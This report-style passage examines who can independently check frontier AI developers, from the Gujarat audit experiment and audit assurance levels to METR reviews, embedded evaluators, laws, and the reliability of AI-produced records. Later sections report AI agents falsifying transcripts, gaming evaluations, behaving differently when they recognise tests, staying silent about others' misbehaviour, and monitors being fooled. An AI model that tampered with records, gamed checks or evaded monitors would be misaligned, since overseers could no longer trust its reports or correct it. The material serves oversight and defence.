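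Most safety teams are probably closer to 40 people than to 400, and only five or six may understand a given safeguard. In a group that small, a manager can often guess who said what from a single technical detail. The reviewer should interview everyone in the group, so that nobody stands out for having taken part, and use the answers mainly to find records. If an engineer says that a monitor failed for three days in May, the reviewer can request its logs for the whole spring and report the failure without mentioning the interview.

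## Who can check a frontier AI developer, and how independent are the checkers?

Internal auditors, outside evaluators and regulators can all check a frontier AI developer, but few are fully independent of it. The developer usually chooses the checker, pays for the work or decides what the checker may see. The best evidence that independence matters comes from an experiment with factories in India, where changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

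### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The state recertified audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors probably never took them.

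Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's regulator in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They put a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

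Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They put many of these just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. The new rules lowered the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

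The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, adds a preliminary finding that raising ordinary government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from any penalty.

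Auditing is easier in Gujarat than in the AI industry for two reasons. A second team could measure the same chimney two weeks later and get a comparable number, whereas much of an AI developer's safety case is judgement. Plants also couldn't turn their auditors away, because the state could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity if the plant failed to submit an audit. An AI developer in the United States can usually refuse to let an evaluator in.

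### Internal audit

Internal auditors are the easiest checkers for a developer to give access to, because they already work within its security systems. However, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that checks at AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how the company is run. They set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function: what to audit, who does the audits, how often to do them, and what the auditors can see.

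Audits of a model, such as a check on whether its dangerous-capability tests are valid, examine the risk most directly. They are also expensive, can delay a release and go out of date fastest. Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer and can use methods from ordinary IT auditing. They can show whether the company would notice an attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

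Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. They are also the easiest to pass while the actual work is in trouble. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers breached in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but had failed to patch a vulnerability it knew about.

The second choice is whether to use employees or outsiders. Employees understand the company and can read sensitive records on site, but those from the safety teams may end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm seems more independent, but it may hope to sell the company other services, and sensitive data would have to leave the building. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive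 records to the executive, and the specialists would rely on answers to checklists. That protects secrets, but the outsiders would be relying on an employee's word for the records in which an undetected error could do the most harm.

Audits are harder to time at an AI developer than at a bank. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They consider annual audits adequate for governance, but suggest reviews lasting six to eight weeks for unexpected events and automated checks for systems that change daily. Auditing everything every quarter would take too much time from the engineers who answer the auditors' questions, and many of those engineers also work on safety.

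The value of an audit depends on what the auditors can see. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether anyone uses it. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors who cannot see the technical records to state that they offer only limited assurance.

The company chooses and pays its internal auditor, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. A board could reduce the problem by setting the chief audit executive's pay and requiring board approval for any dismissal. It could also hire an outside firm to repeat a random fifth of the internal audits, as the researchers did with pollution readings. Nobody has tested this at an AI developer, but the board would at least learn from the repeat audits how often its auditors were wrong.

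### What outside auditors take on trust

An "independent audit" can range from two weeks of prompting a model to years of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors can do | What they take on trust |
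|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Test one system through its interface, read selected documents, interview key staff | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read sample logs and decision records, interview staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
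| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Examine any system, process or decision, and monitor continuously | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspect sites at short notice, test hardware, use logs that reveal tampering | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought level 4 was not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But they give an unflattering account of level 1, which includes the kind of work their own organisations do.

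Auditors at level 1 would miss most watermelon reports, because they can't detect a gap between a company's documents and what its staff do. Auditors start recomputing the company's figures at level 2, where they could find careless work and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a determined fraud or a model the company had never mentioned.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a wrong picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer has many models and versions at once, and that an audit may cover only the best-behaved ones. An auditor who tested the biological-weapons filters on the public version of Claude in late 2025 could have found them working, while the same filters were off on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. Settings also change after an audit ends, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to expire automatically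 when an important assumption no longer holds.

They also recommend a rule from financial auditing that a board could adopt immediately. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion instead of leaving the matter out. Under this rule, no item on a dashboard could be green if the reviewer had asked for the evidence and not received it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

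An outside reviewer can also start from the developer's written argument. Anthropic has published reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the first, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the model had never deliberately performed badly in tests and that its written reasoning was not misleadingly innocent. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

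One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model punished in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question led to a correction only because Anthropic looked into it and reported what it found.

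METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good way to keep the two sources independent. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. A volunteer who knows the subject should be more useful than a random employee, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer model.

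An early version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had corrected many of the problems in between. The corrections improved the report, but readers of the final version could not tell how Anthropic had argued before an outsider intervened. For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions and directing readers to the earlier one.

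METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) relied on similar outside evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research.

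METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews but criticised the reasoning. Anthropic may have been right each time, but a reviewer who needs the company's cooperation is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, so METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement. Reviewing a company's argument is also limited as a check, because the company decides which risks the argument covers.

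### Four developers in one assessment

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose its own question, which was whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. A company reporting on itself would be unlikely to volunteer that its agents could plausibly have started one.

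None of the four could veto the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. They still had a good deal of influence:

- Any company could withdraw, without METR announcing it, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Each could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR noted this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
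- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because it depends on good relationships with the companies.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all of this itself and stands by its conclusions. The silent exit is the most serious weakness. If six companies joined and the two with the worst results left, readers would see a fairly reassuring report on four companies and never learn about the other two. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. The option to leave also gives companies influence even when nobody uses it, because the assessor knows that a harsh draft could make a participant leave. METR could fix this by publishing the list of participants before work starts on the next round,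 which it tentatively plans for late 2026.

The assessment also drew on the work of the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would cover an AI model's written reasoning. A checklist could not have produced either finding, because Anthropic could not have reported a weakness it hadn't found.

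### Evaluators with desks and laptops

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

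- Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions, and can speak to the board directly.
- Developers cannot punish them for unflattering findings, and their funding continues if they publish some.
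- They have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from these terms. Even so, directors could adopt the condition about the board without waiting for management. At Crossrail, executives could weaken the project representative's warnings by reassuring the sponsors. A director who hears directly from an evaluator, before the executives have commented, can at least compare the two accounts.

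On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are much stronger than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

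So far only METR has them. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture would meet the open letter's first condition only if it did no other significant business with Anthropic. A director who reads that several independent evaluators have examined a model should therefore ask which tier each was in and what else it sells to the company.

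UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't send the inspectors away. Long stays can also lead to groupthink, as some people feared at Crossrail. Anthropic and METR could reduce that risk by replacing two of the six researchers each year.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. If Mowshowitz is right, the target has moved, much as a manager might move a deadline. OpenAI described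 this as a first phase, so the access may grow. At the end of each quarter, a board could record the access evaluators have beside the exact wording of the September promise.

### What the law requires

Five sets of rules now address who must check a frontier AI developer. They differ most in whether an outsider can read raw records, such as logs and transcripts, or only the developer's account of them.

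| Rule | Who does the checking | Access to raw records |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, commitment 8 | Whoever the developer makes responsible, inside or outside the company | The developer decides |
| California's SB 53 | The developer first, then state bodies that verify its claims | No general right for outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No general right for outside evaluators |
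| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors, from 2028 | Depends on the access that auditors obtain |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company | The developer decides |

Developers that sign the EU code must make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets the developer choose who that is and how to organise the work. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, is stronger because it allows the European Commission to request documents from a developer and to run its own evaluation of a model, with access that can extend to source code.

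*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify the claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Ziosi et al. think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

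Regulators can't easily verify a developer's claims if they receive only summaries. If a summary says that the developer monitors "most" of its agents, a regulator will find the claim as hard to check as a director who reads it on a dashboard. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce more evidence about one incident than routine reporting does, because each side in an American lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other. But a lawsuit starts after the harm, and few boards or regulators would want to wait that long.

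Audits under the Illinois law will be useful only if the auditors have enough access to check the company's claims. With the access of a level 1 audit, they would still accept most of what the company told them. Their level of access is best settled before the audits begin.

The White House accord is the weakest of the five because it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. A CNBC article, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), notes that the developers' plans for outside evaluators did not specify who would fund the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

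### Who pays, and who is qualified?

Most evaluators are small nonprofits. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in the CNBC article. METR relies on donors, so a developer can't threaten to cut METR's fee, but donors have preferences and can stop giving.

The companies could pay into a central pool like Gujarat's, and an independent body could choose the auditors and have a second team repeat part of their work. This would be cheap by the industry's standards. Level 2 audits cost $1 million or more each, so auditing the accord's six signatories would cost at least $6 million. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke accreditation. They think that at levels 3 and 4 the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

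But paying evaluators differently would not solve the whole problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, yet its staff acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. The restraint in the Frontier Risk Report had the same cause. METR depends on the developers for access more than for money, and a central pool can't provide access that a developer is free to refuse. Gujarat's plants were not free to refuse, and putting AI developers in the same position would take a law that obliges them to admit an auditor they did not choose.

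Qualified evaluators are also in short supply. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, assessed four developers together and supplied two of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. If METR tends to overlook a type of sabotage, it could miss it at several developers at once, and its approval of a second developer would add little assurance to its approval of the first. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would help less when only a few are qualified and each has a different speciality.

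Evaluators also compete with developers for staff. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests that the report was biased, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction. A waiting period would worsen the shortage of evaluators at first, because some people would avoid evaluation work if it closed off better-paid jobs.

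### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without any safeguards. A description of how a filter works could help an attacker get round it. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues, and each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. An evaluator who works for several rivals could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

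Anthropic argues for outside evaluators on the grounds that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It instead shows the information to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. The argument is sound if the outsiders can also describe what they were not allowed to publish. In its first sabotage review, METR did this by comparing the redacted report with the original. It confirmed that the public version marked every cut and judged that, of the cuts, only the details about computing power and the differences between models were material to its assessment.

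Other industries share secrets under controls that AI developers could copy. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" reads the confidential records and has no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator could work on the developer's premises, on a monitored company laptop, and take away only notes that the developer had checked for secrets. Researchers have also tried out software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer, though so far only on small systems that nobody uses commercially.

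Most of the checks a board would want don't require access to the model's weights. A reviewer can recompute the share of security findings closed on time with the ticket history and a system to attack, and can confirm who approved a release from the minutes. Logs of agent activity are more sensitive, because they can contain customers' data and details of unreleased models, but a reviewer can read a random sample on the company's own machines. The danger of theft is a developer's best argument for restricting access to the weights, but it doesn't justify withholding the ticket history.

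Model architecture is a harder case. Anthropic can keep these details out of METR's publications, and its staff may withhold some of them from the embedded team. Yet architecture was crucial to METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR judged that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the design of each company's best model prevented it from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a new design removed that limit, the monitors could still report green while the model did much of its reasoning without writing it down. A developer could protect the design by letting one or two evaluators inspect it on site and publish only whether the limit still holds.

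## Can the checks be trusted when AI systems produce the records?

A board can trust the checks if AI agents cannot change the records behind them, and if people regularly measure how often the AI graders are wrong. If either condition is not met, a status can be falsely green even though everyone who handled it was honest.

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI systems are taking over more of the work of developing AI, including writing code, building training environments and running evaluations. At the invented company, an engineer tested the filter and her managers shortened her result. If an AI agent had run that test and wrongly reported that the filter passed, the error would have entered the reporting chain before the result reached anyone a reviewer could interview.

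In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude, working on their own, did better than human researchers on a problem in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and reached a near-perfect score in five days. The copies also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A dashboard that showed only the score would have been green, and Anthropic discovered the problem because it tried the method outside the test.

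Some models game their tests far more often than others. In 25 scenarios, the startup Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

### Altered transcripts at OpenAI

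Most of the tests in the previous sections end with checking an original record, such as a log or a transcript. In the Hugging Face case, some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of such records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or just over 7%. All the alterations they found were small trials and easy to spot.

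The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier that did the counting missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators' collection consisted mostly of those that had used the board. The 7% therefore describes a group that was already misbehaving, not OpenAI's agents in general.

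The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had not set up that check. At least 20% of the agents in the collection expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. So a developer that tells its agents it will check their records may give them a reason to change those records.

Some agents edited logs they could reach, but the transcripts that the investigators read did not come from those logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see any agent change the source of the transcripts between 7 and 13 July, though they could not rule it out. This was partly because most of the transcripts had small gaps for technical reasons, and a successful deletion could look like one of those gaps. OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its systems after 13 July. The newsletter Platformer warns that if future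 agents succeed in tampering with the records, people may be unable to reconstruct an incident.

A reviewer can't count on other agents to report the tampering either. Platformer notes that the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none of the agents did.

### Investigators who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol

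The investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that took the team some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

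In their example, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, which made the write-up "substantially misleading". The investigators then asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it was more lenient than the first. It replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the repository's owner might have too, as far as the attacker knew.

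The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied. But they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled them elsewhere, and were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The investigators' count of messages on the board is fairly reliable, because they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable, because it came largely from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model judged the agents leniently, it would have produced the same finding even if deception was more common.

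### Models that recognise a test

A genuine record, fairly analysed, can still mislead if the model behaved differently because it was in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may be able to detect it only by examining the model's internal workings.

Anthropic looks for both kinds. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes these figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

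| Model | Audit transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. A board would need that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and 2% of the audits it doesn't recognise, but never in audits it recognises. If it recognises 32% of audits, it will misbehave in 1.36% of all audits. If its successor recognises 43% and is otherwise identical, that rate will be 1.14%. The board would see misbehaviour fall by about a sixth, although the rate in real tasks had not changed. The error would be worse if the model mainly recognised the most serious scenarios, which may also be the least realistic.

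Google has the same difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Google's new model, and that the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. It quotes a passage of the model's reasoning in which the model decides against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into a form computers can run) because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The outcome was good, but the model would lose that reason if it thought nobody was watching.

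Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The Anthropic research model that broke into a real company's application during a cybersecurity test stopped when it recognised the system was real, which suggests it had thought the attack was harmless. A developer therefore can't correct for this awareness by always adjusting its audit results in the same direction.

It could instead give a model two versions of the same task, one that is plainly a test and one copied closely from real use, and compare its behaviour. If the model behaves the same way in both, its awareness of being tested matters much less. Realistic copies take a lot of work to make, and if the model recognises one as a test, the comparison would wrongly count its behaviour there as behaviour in real use.

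### An automation index that Claude rates

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

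Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and has acknowledged using its own models for the ratings. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, partly from records it may have helped write. The direction of any bias is unknown. Claude might overstate its role by taking credit for decisions that a person made in conversation and never wrote down, or understate it by mistaking a person's routine approval for close direction.

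A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone. But if Anthropic used a newer model to rate August's records than for February's, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. A reviewer could check this by having one model rate both months' records, and could also ask people outside the teams concerned to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. Their ratings would need checking too, since METR considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence about automation.

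Even a correct index would not show how much faster Anthropic's research is going. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But if tasks that used to fill 26% of everyone's time now took no time, and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The remaining steps limit the gain, and at Anthropic one of them is human review of the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

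Anthropic's safety framework sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Five days after publishing the index, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3, for a newer internal model. That range includes the threshold. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, a close relative of that model, had not crossed the threshold. An outside estimate of the speed-up is more useful here than a more precise index would be, because it measures the pace of progress and Claude's own rating does not determine the result.

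### Records that agents cannot change

The most basic remedy is to send each record directly to a separate system that allows new entries but not edits, and that no agent has permission to manage. The record should come from the machine that carries out the action rather than from the agent's account of it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents could edit some logs but apparently not the real transcripts, so even partial separation helped.

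This takes storage and engineering time, and it makes legitimate corrections harder. If a customer's private data ends up in the log, the company needs a way to remove it without giving anyone a general power to delete records. The separation also has to hold after a break-in. The investigators' copy of the message board dates from 20 July, by which time agents had reportedly gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have changed the messages, but could not be sure.

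A second record that someone else keeps is better still. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts matched its account. The agents would have had to alter both companies' records in the same way to hide a later attack.

Within one company, a reviewer can check an AI's reading of events against data that ordinary software collects. When Anthropic had a model classify sessions of its coding tool, the automatically collected data showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code. That is good agreement, but a reviewer would also want to know how many sessions with code changes the model put in other categories.

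### Graders from another developer

If GPT-5.6 Sol grades OpenAI's agents too leniently, a model from another company might be less lenient. Some readers of the Hugging Face report asked whether the investigators could have used Claude, or a model whose weights are public. Using a rival's model would require the developer to send the rival transcripts that contain trade secrets. The developer could run a model with public weights on its own machines, but that model may be less capable than the agents it grades.

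Switching to a model from another developer does not remove faults that all the models share. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a response broke a rule, first giving them only that rule and then a longer set that included it. In one case, an AI response encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep and did not suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the response broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all of OpenAI's published rules for its models, including that one.

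Every model tested became less consistent as the rule set grew, and its judgments almost always became more lenient. A developer that adds 20 rules to its grader's instructions may therefore record fewer violations of the old ones.

Liao and colleagues found that clearer rules and further training of the judge both improved consistency, while telling it to reason in a set structure did not reliably help. A reviewer could also make the grader check one rule at a time. With 50 rules, this requires 50 readings of every transcript, so it may be practical only for a sample of transcripts or for the most serious rules.

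### Human readers and planted errors

In November 2026 Anthropic recommended that developers check AI graders against human experts and report the statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The volume of material makes human checking difficult. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, Mint reports. People therefore see about one flagged case in 2,000, and only after automated systems have ranked them.

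Suppose people also read a random sample of 59 cases each week from those the automated review had closed. By the discovery formula, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly closed case in any week in which 5% of the closed cases should have stayed open. If the share were only 1%, they would have about the same chance over five weeks. But if each transcript were a million tokens long and took 50 hours to read, reading 59 a week would require about 74 full-time staff. People could read random extracts instead, but a misleading summary is hard to recognise without the events that came before it.

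People also disagree. Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few for reliable results, and that more than ten are generally needed, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. How many raters are needed depends on the question. One reader with a network log can establish whether an agent connected to the internet, but readers might reasonably disagree about whether its report was misleading.

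Planting cases with known answers takes less work as a way to measure a grader's errors. In this invented example, a grader reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 500, so the dashboard shows a violation rate of 5%. People read the 500 and confirm 400 violations. Staff had also mixed in 200 transcripts with violations they had written themselves, which are not counted in these totals, and the grader caught 80 of them, or 40%. If it catches real violations at the same rate, the 400 are 40% of about 1,000. The true rate is then about 10%, twice the figure on the dashboard. Because staff planted only 200 cases, the total could be anywhere from about 850 to 1,200.

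Like staged incidents, planted transcripts may be easier to catch than real ones, and graders may recognise them as tests and read them more carefully. Staff could reduce both problems by adapting real incidents, but they would need to keep writing new transcripts, since a model that had seen the old ones in training might remember the answers.

### What AI reviewers make possible

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that people could not do most of this work. Wijk and colleagues considered a similar investigation in the same time "completely infeasible" without AI. By their last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, AI could process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes, while one person would need more than 30 working years to read them.

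Routine monitoring also needs help from AI. Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Spending ten seconds reviewing each decision would have taken roughly 16,500 people working full time that month. Human reviewers alone would have had to skip nearly all the decisions, so an AI monitor that misses some attacks can still be a great improvement.

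AI could also make recomputation routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. An internal auditor could use such a system to recalculate every figure on a dashboard each night. However, a model in this test is told to reproduce the published result, while an auditor needs one that will report a mismatch. The auditor could check whether a system does this by changing a few of the reported figures and counting how many it flags.

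An AI reviewer's warnings are much easier to check than its approvals. A person can check a warning in minutes by reading the transcript passage the reviewer cites, but when the reviewer finds nothing in a million transcripts, there is no passage to read. That result is only as reliable as the reviewer's measured ability to find problems. The dashboard should therefore show the share of planted violations that the reviewer missed that month next to every "no violations found".
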